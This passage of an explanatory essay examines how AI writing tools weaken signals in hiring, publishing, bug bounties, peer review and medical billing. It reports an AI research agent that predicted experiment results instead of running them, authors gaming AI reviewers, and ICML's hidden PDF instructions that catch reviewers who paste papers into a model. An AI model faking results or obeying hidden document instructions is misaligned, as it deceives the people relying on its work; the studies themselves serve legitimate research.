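The two groups of workers were not very similar. Those with access had been sending about 19 bids in an active week, against two for the others. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month before the launch, and Cui and colleagues have to assume that its effect had levelled off by then. The result for tailoring holds up under moderate departures from their assumptions. A second result, that access raised a worker's chance of a callback by 5.2%, does not. (A callback here is a private message from the employer.)

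### How employers responded

Employers reacted within a month. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the correlation between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The correlation with callbacks fell by about half among employers who had recently hired on the site and by just over a quarter among the rest.

The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool, but also by 36% for letters written without it. Some applicants in the second group may have used ChatGPT, which Cui and colleagues couldn't observe. Still, an employer who can't reliably tell the two kinds of letter apart has to discount both, including letters that people wrote themselves.

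Employers turned to workers' records instead. Reputation's correlation with callbacks rose by 22%, but its correlation with offers barely changed. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project.

These market-wide results compare the months before and after the launch without a control group, so GPT-4 and other events of 2023 may have contributed. Tailoring also explained little of the variation in callbacks, about 0.03% before the launch and 0.01% afterwards.

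This is a damping response in the two-sided loop described earlier, because employers cut the reward for tailoring as tailoring became more common. But in Galdin and Silbert's data, average tailoring scores kept rising after the launch, while the increase in hiring associated with a three-point higher score fell from 30–40% to about 10%.

In the linear model, producers supply less of a proxy when it benefits them less. This makes sense if producing it takes effort, but a worker who can generate a letter with one click saves almost no effort by stopping. Employers could therefore give tailored letters less weight and still receive just as many.

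### A simulated market without signals

Galdin and Silbert used a structural model to estimate whom employers would hire if letters carried no information, since neither set of results shows this. A structural model represents the choices that produced the data and can also predict choices under different conditions.

Each worker in the model has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the letter. Effort is easier for able workers, and it determines the letter's score, with some random error. Employers weigh the price, the score and visible traits such as reputation and country. Galdin and Silbert fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT. They first estimated how the chance of winning a job varied with price and effort, then worked out the ability and cost that would make each worker's actual choices the best ones.

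They then simulated a market in which writing takes no effort and letters reveal nothing, with everything else unchanged. Employers there hire workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed such a shift on Freelancer.com. In 2024, employers there still valued a better letter more than half as much as before, measured by the equivalent price cut. The simulation leaves out other effects of language models, such as helping weaker programmers do better work.

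Much of the shift comes from competition on price. Able workers tend to have somewhat higher costs, so they lose jobs when employers have little besides price to judge them by. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost lose the most, with 24% fewer hires. The average winning bid falls by 5%, from about $108 to $103. Employers are roughly as well off as before, because lower wages offset the lower ability of the workers they hire, but workers as a group are 4% worse off.

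The simulation helps explain why Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring. Even when letters give employers no information, the share of jobs filled falls only from 40.9% to 40.2%. Total hiring can therefore stay nearly the same while who gets the work changes a lot. The simulation matches the wage data less well, since wages fell 5% in the simulation but held steady in the real market. However, letters in the real market had lost only part of their value, and the data end five months after the launch.

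### Who bears the cost

A new freelancer could once compete with an established one by writing a careful letter. If employers look at reviews instead, the newcomer needs a job to earn the reviews that would help win one. Cui and colleagues suggest that the shift to reputation may therefore favour established workers, but they didn't measure what happened to newcomers. They expect more serious problems in college admissions and first-time job searches, where no review score can replace the letter.

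In the simulation, the change in a worker's hiring rate depends much less on reputation than on ability. Reputation and other visible traits explain only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability, so a worker's record is a poor substitute for the letter. Weak newcomers gain because employers can no longer spot them. Able newcomers can no longer show their ability through the letter and have no record to offer instead, so they have the most reason to worry.

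Help with writing doesn't always have this effect. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier study of a similar market, where software that corrected spelling and grammar helped job seekers get hired without making employers less satisfied. Galdin and Silbert argue that the effect depends largely on why people write. In a crowded market, applicants use a language model to look as good as possible for any job. Where jobs are easier to find, they might use it to explain which jobs suit them, which would make their letters more informative.

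### Limits on applications

Employers on Freelancer.com didn't have to read every application. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 12 of the 29 applications for an average job before ChatGPT, and about 17 of 63 afterwards. A funding agency or journal that commits to assessing every submission can't limit its workload by reading only some of them.

From 25 September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, limits each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project, to six applications a year (NIH, 2025). Resubmissions count towards the six, but training and conference grants are exempt. An application counts towards the year in which NIH's advisory council is due to review it, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*, so an application sent late in one year can use up part of the next year's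 allowance.

NIH justified the cap with evidence that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It did not say how many investigators had done this, but said that relatively few people average more than six applications a year. The cap therefore targets the people who submit the most applications and leaves most researchers, including newcomers with a single proposal, free to apply as before.

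Investigators whom the cap does affect must choose which applications to submit, even if a writing tool lets them draft many more, because a seventh would have to replace one of the other six. An investigator with 40 drafts must pick the best, which gives reviewers some information, but the cap doesn't make any single application easier to judge. NIH also refuses to treat applications that AI has substantially developed as the applicant's original ideas, and plans to identify them with detection software. Cui and colleagues describe current detectors as error-prone and unreliable.

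A cap on applications per person also doesn't limit how many people apply. When Freelancer.com introduced its writing tool, it already capped bids at 6 a month for free members, 50 on the Basic plan and 100 on Plus. Cui and colleagues think the cap may be why they saw no surge in bids. But over the longer period that Galdin and Silbert studied, applications rose by 80%, from about 960,000 before ChatGPT to 1.7 million after. The number of workers applying rose by 46%, and applications per worker rose by 23%.

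### Rules about who may submit

arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, has restricted both what people can post and who can post it. Under a policy announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer science section considers review articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review at a journal or conference. A review article surveys existing work and a position paper argues for a view, so neither needs new results. arXiv's statement, which 404 Media quoted, said that language models had made papers of this kind "fast and easy to write". It presented the change mainly as stricter enforcement of old rules. The rule spares arXiv's volunteer moderators by relying on the judgement of other reviewers, who have to read the papers first.

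A second rule directly burdens newcomers. Since 21 January 2026, first-time posters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Previously, an email address from a reputable university or research institute was enough. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. At least at this stage, a newcomer with good work but no contacts is therefore worse off than an established author with poor work.

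arXiv's penalty for careless use of AI is better targeted. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). The penalty costs careful authors little beyond the time they spend checking, so it restores some of the difference in cost that signalling depends on. But arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist, and a competent fake would pass.

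### The end of curl's bug bounty

The software project curl tried several of these remedies before it withdrew the reward. It develops a free program for transferring data, installed on billions of devices, and began paying people who reported security flaws in 2019. Through the scheme, the project confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000 in rewards. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, announced that the payments would stop at the end of January 2026. He explained that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from over 15% to below 5% in 2025.

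Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report. That is at least 1.5 hours of work per report, so each real vulnerability takes at least 10 hours to find if 15% of reports are confirmed, and at least 30 hours if 5% are. Obvious AI junk made up only about a fifth of submissions in the first half of 2025. Stenberg thought many of the other poor reports came from people misled by AI tools.

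Milder measures had failed. LWN reported that Stenberg added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped a little.

Others suggested an entry fee, refundable if the report proved sound. This would be a costly signal in Spence's sense. With a $50 fee, someone whose reports are sound 90% of the time would lose an average of $5 per report, while someone whose reports are sound 5% of the time would lose $47.50. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and disputes would create more work and a fee would also deter some people with real findings.

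The junk reports stopped, but by April 2026 reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the confirmed share was back to 15–16%, as Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Almost every report now involved AI. If money had been the main attraction, removing it should have reduced the number of reports.

Better AI tools probably explain more of the change. In an informal poll, maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. The bounty may still have contributed to the earlier junk, but money alone can't explain it, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no comparable rise in reports during 2025.

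Trust returned because maintainers can check a security report in a way that employers can't check a cover letter. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg notes that reports now often come with a good "reproducer", which maintainers can run to trigger the flaw. Once they have seen the program fail, the effort behind the report doesn't matter. curl had never had much trouble with junk in proposed code changes, because about 200 automated checks run on each change before a person needs to review it.

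Maintainers' time is still scarce. By mid-2026 curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and someone still had to judge how serious each flaw was, write the fix and publish a warning. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now asks reporters to "invest a few extra minutes" in explaining the problem in their own words, which moves a little of the work back to them.

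The project went further in October 2026, when Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that reports of low or medium severity would have to go to curl's public issue tracker from the 26th. Over 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity. Outsiders can now help assess and document these flaws, but attackers can also read about them before a fix is ready.

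## When AI evaluators judge AI-written work

Employers on Freelancer.com read cover letters themselves and learned to discount tailored ones. An institution can also cope with many submissions by having a language model read them. Applicants and authors then have a reason to write for that model, and the easiest way is to have another model write for them. When writing takes less effort, people submit more, which makes automated reading even more attractive.

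This loop amplifies machine-style writing only if AI judges reward that style more than human judges would. If both rewarded it equally, replacing human judges with AI judges would not change authors' incentives.

### Self-preference and AI–AI bias

*Self-preference* is the tendency of a language model acting as judge to favour its own text. Researchers measure it by showing the judge two texts about the same person or product, one of which it wrote, and counting how often it picks its own. A high count can also occur because the model's text is better, or because the judge favours text written by any AI model, which researchers call *AI–AI bias*.

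Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, allowed for quality by asking people to make the same choices as the models. They took 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a description by a person, and had language models write a second description. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then chose which item to recommend. With GPT-4 as the writer, the results were:

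| Text | AI judges chose the GPT-4 version | People chose the GPT-4 version |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertisements | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Film plot summaries | 70% | 58% |

The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of text, and the models are old. When GPT-3.5 wrote the texts, the gap for films disappeared.

A tendency to choose the first item may also have hidden some of the bias toward AI text. GPT-4 chose the first item in 73% of the film pairs. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, but this only partly corrects the problem. Even with both orders shown, a judge that picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and the AI text in 90% of its other choices, would pick the AI text only 58% of the time overall.

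### Résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, began with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. For each one, several models wrote a new version of the opening summary from the rest of the résumé. A judge then saw two summaries of the same candidate and picked the stronger. Xu and colleagues define self-preference as a difference between two probabilities:

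P(judge picks a summary it wrote) − P(judge picks a summary it didn't write)

After statistical controls for features such as length, tone and grammar, the larger models chose their own summaries more often than the human ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. The smallest model showed no such preference. The judge had to choose one summary from each pair, so a difference of 82 points means that it chose its own 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. A difference of 67 points means 83.5% and 16.5%. Other writers sometimes misquote these differences as the share of choices that went to the judge's own text.

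Statistical controls can miss some aspects of quality, so Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare summaries. The three models they checked this way still tended to choose their own summaries when the raters thought the human-written one was better.

Comparisons between models gave much weaker results. With the same controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two other models by 12 and 15.5 points, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When human ratings were the measure of quality, none of the self-preference estimates was statistically significant. Most of the bias against human résumés may therefore be a preference for AI text in general.

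To see how this could affect a shortlist, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates, each entered twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the AI evaluator. The evaluator then picked four of the ten résumés. Across occupations, résumés with its own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting.

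That is the advantage over an applicant who uses no AI. It shrinks as AI use spreads, because applicants who all use the same tool gain no advantage over one another.

Telling the judge to ignore who wrote a résumé lowered GPT-4o's bias toward its own writing from 82 to 61 points and Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote brought both to 30 or below. But a panel that chose at random would show no self-preference, so a smaller bias doesn't prove that the panel picks better candidates.

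### When every applicant uses AI

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which AI writes every cover letter and only the choice of model differs. For each of ten jobs, eleven models each wrote cover letters for 50 candidates. Nine were commercial models, which also served as evaluators, and two were small models that run free on a laptop. The evaluators scored each candidate from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together. With four repetitions, this came to 414,000 evaluations.

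When evaluators saw only the letter, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, 0.45 points above the average writer's letter for the same candidate. Those by the laptop model Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest, 0.53 points below average. When evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. For comparison, strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points when evaluators saw only the CV.

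Self-preference was also small in that more realistic condition. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the most, scoring its own letters 0.22 above its average. About half of that gap reflects the letters' general popularity, since the nine evaluators together scored them 0.10 above average. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no self-preference.

Small differences in score can still change a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues ranked each pool by CV, gave the top 25 candidates letters from one model and the bottom 25 letters from another, and counted how many of the top 25 fell off the shortlist. Roughly 8% did even when everybody used the same model. In the worst pairing, where the strong candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the others used DeepSeek V3.2, the mismatch displaced another 7.3%, or about 1.8 out of 25, nearly doubling the total.

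Among real applicants, the strong candidates wouldn't all use the worst tool, and none of these candidates had applied for the jobs in question. However, the CV didn't make every evaluator fairer. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked writers more unequally after seeing it, and on some pairings it displaced as many as 3.2 of the 25.

Ordinary features of style explain most of the pattern. Pagan and colleagues found that properties such as word count, readability and emotional tone accounted for almost exactly as much of the variation in scores as the writer's identity did. This leaves little for models' recognition of a hidden signature to explain. In the letter-only condition, evaluators rewarded similarity to the job advertisement by far the most, nearly three times as much as readability.

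Similarity to the advertisement is much like the tailoring that those human employers came to discount. An AI screener with fixed instructions keeps rewarding it as before until somebody changes the screener, so *s* in the linear loop is zero instead of negative. Automating the judgement can therefore remove a damping response even if the AI starts out no more biased than the people it replaces.

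### A simulated conference

Peer review raises the same problem, except that rejected authors can revise and try again. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated several rounds of review and revision in *LLM-REVal*. They took 100 human-written papers that had been submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and had an AI research agent write papers from the same keywords. AI reviewers scored all the papers, and those averaging at least 6 out of 10 were accepted.

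The reviewers accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones. The average scores were much closer, at 6.21 and 5.94, but the cutoff fell between them. Reviewers based on four different model families showed the same pattern, which again points to AI–AI bias more than to strict self-preference.

The research agent saved time and money by predicting the results of its experiments instead of running them. This was a serious flaw in the AI papers, and the reviewers couldn't see it. Human annotators compared the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%.

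An AI system then revised the rejected papers in line with their reviews. All the AI papers had been accepted by the third round, but 5% of the human papers were still being rejected after the sixth. These papers tended to discuss risks, bias or limitations, and human reviewers at ICLR had accepted one of them. Some of the revisions were real improvements, though. Annotators checked 174 criticisms that an author could fix by rewriting, and judged that the revised AI papers had improved on 81 of them.

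Only the authors adapt in this simulation. The AI reviewers keep the same standards and no new papers arrive, so the simulation can't show whether the whole feedback loop amplifies itself.

### Revising a paper to please an AI reviewer

A single rewrite by a language model can raise the score a paper gets from AI reviewers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a model a paper and an AI review of it and asked for a better version. This process, which they call *paper laundering*, raised scores by an average of 0.45 points. Conferences generally let authors use AI to improve their writing, so authors can do this without breaking the rules.

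Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, object that this prompt didn't restrict the model to cosmetic changes, so some papers may have changed in substance. Their own experiment used 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system for the main conferences on computational linguistics. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper and edited it in response, ten times over, under one of three sets of instructions:

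- The *cosmetic* setting (which Hatzel and colleagues call "constrained") allowed only superficial edits.
- The *default* setting resembled the laundering prompt, without the parts that might invite deeper changes.
- The *adversarial* setting encouraged whatever would get the paper accepted, including made-up evidence.

They also had the model review each unedited paper again, to see how much scores move by chance.

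| Setting | Score rose | No change | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Default | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Adversarial | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| Cosmetic | 36% | 42% | 22% |

After cosmetic editing, 36% of papers rose, nine percentage points more than the share that rose with no editing. The effect is statistically clear but small. It was larger for papers that the conferences had rejected, of which 42% rose and 19% fell.

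Permission to cheat didn't help, perhaps because the model rarely used it. It mostly embellished the description of methods, and Hatzel and colleagues suggest that its safety training kept it from inventing evidence. Inconsistencies introduced by the new material may also have lowered some papers' scores.

The editor practised on the same model that gave the final score. Hatzel and colleagues didn't test whether the gains carry over to a different AI reviewer or to human reviewers.

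### Compared with what human reviewers do

Human reviewers are a weak standard for comparison. In Hatzel and colleagues' data, the correlation between two people's overall scores for the same paper was 0.264, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the NeurIPS conference sent some papers to two separate committees in 2021, each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted.

Qwen3.6-35B's scores had a correlation of 0.281 with human scores, averaged over five prompts. But Hatzel and colleagues compared each AI score with the closest human score, which makes the model look better than it is. By average error, even the best combination of model and prompt was only slightly better than giving every paper 2.5. It missed the human average by 0.65 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68.

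Some models are also lenient. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers and found that Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points too high. GPT-5.4 was about half a point stricter than human reviewers at ICLR. If leniency were the same for every paper, organisers could correct for it by raising the score needed for acceptance, but the models tended to be most generous to weak papers.

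AI reviewing is easier to game than human reviewing, even though human reviewers often disagree with one another. When that disagreement is random, authors have no consistent preference to write for. Authors can also run a draft past a likely AI reviewer ten times before submitting it, which they can't do with the person who will review the paper.

### Is the higher score undeserved?

An author who improves a paper's writing for an AI reviewer may also help human readers. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises papers to score well on criteria that predict citations, with instructions not to change the experimental results. Human experts preferred the revised papers to the originals 79% of the time.

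This matters for the direction of the loop. Let *a* be the share of reviews that AI writes, and let *g*ᴬ and *g*ᴴ be the number of points that polishing adds to an AI review and a human review. The expected gain from polishing is

*g*ᴴ + *a*(*g*ᴬ − *g*ᴴ)

Automation raises *a*, which increases the reward for polishing only if *g*ᴬ is larger than *g*ᴴ. Suppose that *g*ᴬ is the 0.45 points that Baumann and colleagues found and that polish doesn't affect human reviewers' scores. If AI writes 21% of reviews, polishing raises a paper's average score by about 0.09 points. If AI writes half of them, the gain is 0.23. But if polishing also adds 0.45 points to a human review, the gain is 0.45 regardless of how many reviews AI writes.

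The truth probably lies between these cases. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment on abstracts, people also preferred GPT-4's version, but less often than the AI judges did. Hatzel and colleagues call for a direct test, in which both human and AI reviewers would judge the same papers before and after editing.

### How much reviewing AI already does

The 21% in that example is an estimate for ICLR 2026. Pangram, which sells AI-text detection software, classified 15,899 of the conference's reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Authors seem to rely on AI less than reviewers do, since 61% of submissions were mostly human-written and only 9% were more than half AI text. As a check, Pangram ran the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and reports that it classified none of them as fully AI-generated.

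Most of this automation comes from individual reviewers choosing to use AI, not from the conference assigning papers to it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* that AI-assisted reviews devote more space to summarising a paper and less to its originality.

Official trials have been more cautious. Baumann and colleagues describe three of them:

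- NeurIPS 2024 offered authors an AI assistant that checked papers against the conference's requirements. It was helpful, but authors could game it.
- ICLR 2025 gave reviewers AI feedback on their drafts in a study of over 20,000 reviews, and 27% of those who received feedback revised what they had written.
- AAAI, another large AI conference, supplied complete AI reviews alongside the human ones in 2026. In a survey, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but also thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to make technical errors of their own.

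### Does volume lead to more automation?

Experiments support the claims that AI judges are biased and that authors can raise the scores those judges give. The claim that the resulting volume of submissions leads institutions to automate further is an inference. Baumann and colleagues assume it when they describe organisers turning to AI to deliver decisions on time, but they don't test it.

ICLR submissions rose from 489 in 2017 to 4,915 in 2023 and 10,497 in 2025, according to Wu and colleagues, and Baumann and colleagues count 19,490 in 2026. The tenfold increase between 2017 and 2023 can't be due to ChatGPT, which was released after the 2023 conference's submission deadline. AI writing may have added to the growth since then. Pagan and colleagues cite a hiring study by Wiles and Horton in which giving generative AI to both sides of the market increased applications without making matches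 more efficient.

Human reviewing has grown as well. ICLR papers received about 3.1 reviews each in 2017. In 2026 they received 3.9, of which 3.1 were not fully AI-generated. Papers therefore still got about as many reviews with at least some human input as they did in 2017, although people may have put less work into each one.

Reviewers might turn to AI for reasons other than overload. Wu and colleagues found that the shift to longer, more standardised reviews was especially marked among reviewers with little confidence in their own assessment. These reviewers may have wanted help with an unfamiliar subject. Conference growth could contribute to this by forcing conferences to send papers to people outside their field. However, nobody has shown that reviewers with more papers to read use more AI.

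Conferences have also responded to the volume of submissions by requiring more work from people. ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, required authors to nominate one qualified reviewer per paper submitted in 2026, and anyone with four or more papers had to help run the reviewing. The conference could reject all the papers of anyone who neglected these duties. Such rules make the supply of human reviewers grow with the number of papers, so rising submissions put less pressure on conferences to automate reviewing.

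### The rules adopted in 2026

Conferences disagree about how reviewers may use AI. ICLR let reviewers use it to write reviews for its 2026 meeting, but required both authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for the model's output. It also rejected, without review, papers that used a language model extensively and didn't disclose it.

ICML's Policy A banned reviewers from using language models, while its Policy B let them use the models to understand a paper and polish their own text. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could insist on Policy A for their papers only if they were willing to follow it in their own reviewing. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, leimao writes that reviewers under Policy B still could not ask a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, an outline of the review or the review itself.

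To enforce the rules, ICML hid instructions in the submitted PDFs that would make a language model put particular phrases into its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that after people confirmed the violations, the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, from 398 reviewers who had broken the rules. This penalty works because the reviewers also submit papers.

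ICML flagged about 1% of its reviews, while Pangram classified 21% of ICLR's as fully AI-generated. The ban may have deterred some reviewers, but the two figures can't show how many. Hidden phrases catch only reviewers who give the PDF to a model and paste in its answer without noticing the phrases, while Pangram's detector is designed to detect AI writing of any origin.

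## Automated billing against automated claims review

Medical billing in the United States is more adversarial than conference reviewing, where reviewers don't earn money by scoring a paper too low. A hospital earns more if its bills describe sicker patients, an insurer saves money if it can dispute those descriptions, and both now use AI.

### Why a diagnosis code is worth money

Insurers can't see how ill a patient was, so they pay hospitals according to the codes on the bill, which serve as a proxy for severity. The main diagnosis and any operation place a hospital stay in a *diagnosis-related group*, or DRG. Many groups have two or three tiers, and a *secondary diagnosis* (a condition other than the main reason for the stay) can move the stay into a higher one. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, gives each tier a payment weight based on the average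 resources its patients use (Crespin et al., 2024, *Upcoding Linked to up to Two Thirds of Growth in Highest Intensity*). The hospital generally receives that weight multiplied by a base rate, whatever it spends on the patient. Office visits work in a similar way, with codes that run up to level 5 for the most complex.

*Coding intensity* is how ill the codes make a given group of patients look. It can rise because hospitals record real conditions that they used to leave out, or because they bill for more severe illness than the patients had, which is called upcoding.

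Suppose a patient loses some blood during bowel surgery. A test the next day shows low haemoglobin, but a second test looks better, and the patient needs no transfusion. Based on the first result, an AI tool scanning the record suggests anaemia as a secondary diagnosis. A doctor confirms it, which moves the stay up a payment tier. If the insurer pays $15,000 times the tier's weight, and the weight rises from 1.7 to 2.5, the hospital receives $37,500 instead of $25,500.

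The insurer's software then compares the diagnosis with the treatment and finds no transfusion. The insurer may ask for the medical record, or it may pay for the lower tier, a practice called *downcoding*. The hospital can appeal, perhaps with a letter that another AI tool drafted.

The hospital may have followed the rules exactly. Coding guidelines let it report a secondary condition that it monitored, even without treating it. The second blood test could count as monitoring, though it cost far less than $12,000.

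### Coding intensity before AI

Hospitals were looking for such diagnoses long before they had these tools. Crespin and colleagues, as summarised by RAND (2024), studied hospital records from five states and found that the number of discharges coded at the highest intensity rose by 41% between 2011 and 2019. They estimated that it would have risen by 13% without changes in coding behaviour, and they associated the extra coding with $14.6 billion in hospital payments in 2019. The Massachusetts Health Policy Commission (2023) found that coding intensity in that state kept rising through 2021.

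In an interview quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the health economist Christopher Whaley describes AI as accelerating the use of incentives that already existed. To show that AI has made a difference, a study therefore has to find a rise beyond the earlier trend.

### The insurers' figures

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of 34 insurers that together cover about one in three Americans, estimated in September 2026 that more intensive coding had cost its members $942 million between 2023 and 2025. The share of inpatient cases billed as complex had risen from 37% to 40%, according to Common Dreams' *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices*. About $653 million of the cost came from secondary diagnoses that moved some 55,000 extra cases into higher-paying categories. Digital Trends'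 *There's another reason to scoff at AI* puts the added cost at about $11,800 per case.

The association also looked for the extra treatment that sicker patients would need. Hospitals with the fastest growth in coding classified more bowel procedures as complex, but their use of intensive care, transfusions and repeat operations was similar or lower, and their patients' stays were similar or shorter. Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, accepted that some of the coding could be correct but thought upcoding with the help of technology was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

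*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the association's data partner, used claims from insurers with about 62 million members. It calculated what inpatient stays in 2024–25 would have cost if the share coded as complex had remained at its 2022–23 level. This removes the effect of price increases, but not of a real change in how ill patients were. The study attributed about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member, or roughly 1.8 percentage points, to coding intensity.

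They then compared the tenth of hospitals where the complex share grew most with all the others. Between spring 2022 and early 2025, the share rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the fast-growing group and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest. Sorting hospitals by growth guarantees some gap between the groups. They didn't sort hospitals by whether they used AI, so the link to AI rests mainly on timing.

But the growth didn't speed up as AI spread. In the fast-growing group, the quarterly figures averaged 48.7% in the year to March 2023, which Wennberg and colleagues treat as a baseline before significant AI adoption. The average rose by 4.6 points the next year and by 4.1 the year after. A group average can hide sudden jumps at individual hospitals, and Luke Chalker, who worked on the research, described such jumps in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*. Matching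 each jump to the date that hospital adopted a tool would be much better evidence.

The clearest mismatch between codes and treatment was in maternity care, where the researchers compared diagnoses of anaemia with transfusions:

| Hospitals | Admissions coded with anaemia, spring 2022 | Early 2025 | Admissions with a transfusion, spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia coding grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
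| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the first group, transfusions rose by half from a low base, but this added only 0.4 points, compared with 8.3 for the diagnosis.

Stronger evidence of wrong codes comes from an audit at one hospital system, where the share of maternity admissions coded with anaemia rose from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. A Blue Cross insurer had its own obstetrician review the cases, and Wennberg and colleagues report that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, at most 4.7% of admissions had a valid anaemia diagnosis, so most of the increase came from wrong codes. This system was one of the largest outliers in the country, though, and the insurer would save money by rejecting the codes.

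### The hospitals' replies

Hospitals say their patients are sicker because the population is ageing and easier cases have moved to outpatient clinics. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a 5% rise in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence. But that index is an average of payment weights, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. Ageing also affects hospitals generally, so it is a poor explanation for why complex coding rose three times as fast at a tenth of them as at the rest.

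It is more plausible that hospitals used to miss real diagnoses. The maternity units with the fastest growth started at about half the anaemia rate of the others, so some of their increase may be catching up. Transfusion is also only one treatment for anaemia, and mild cases often don't need it. Whaley thinks many of the newly recorded conditions are legitimate, while others make no difference to the patient's care.

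Even accurate codes can lead insurers to overpay. If hospitals once recorded anaemia mainly in severe cases, the price of the higher payment tier reflects what severe cases cost. A tool that finds all the mild cases adds patients who cost less to treat, and the insurer pays the old price for them until somebody recalculates it. The code also becomes a less reliable indicator of what a patient's treatment costs.

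### AI scribes and office visits

An *AI scribe* listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, which can support a higher billing code for the visit. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* studied six health systems that had adopted scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at high levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established ones, according to HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*.

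All six systems used scribes, so comparing them with one another can't isolate the scribes' effect. The rules for choosing a visit code also changed in 2021. Allison Oakes, Trilliant Health's chief research officer, told TechTarget that the shift in coding probably means doctors had been under-coding, either because their notes were incomplete or because they feared accusations of fraud.

A peer-reviewed study in JAMA followed clinicians at five academic health systems for more than two years. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that AI scribes were associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day and half an extra visit a week. mHealth Spot's *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month* reports a gain in visit revenue of about $167 a month per doctor.

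Vendors' marketing figures are much higher. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a document distributed by Suki, which sells scribes, about a health system that gained $1,004 a month per provider after adopting one. Among established patients, level 5 visits rose 5% and level 4 visits rose 7%. The gap would make sense if most of the money came from higher codes rather than extra visits. But a vendor's showcase customer may not be typical, and the JAMA study focused on time and visit numbers, so it doesn't establish how much scribes raise the code for a given visit.

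### How insurers respond

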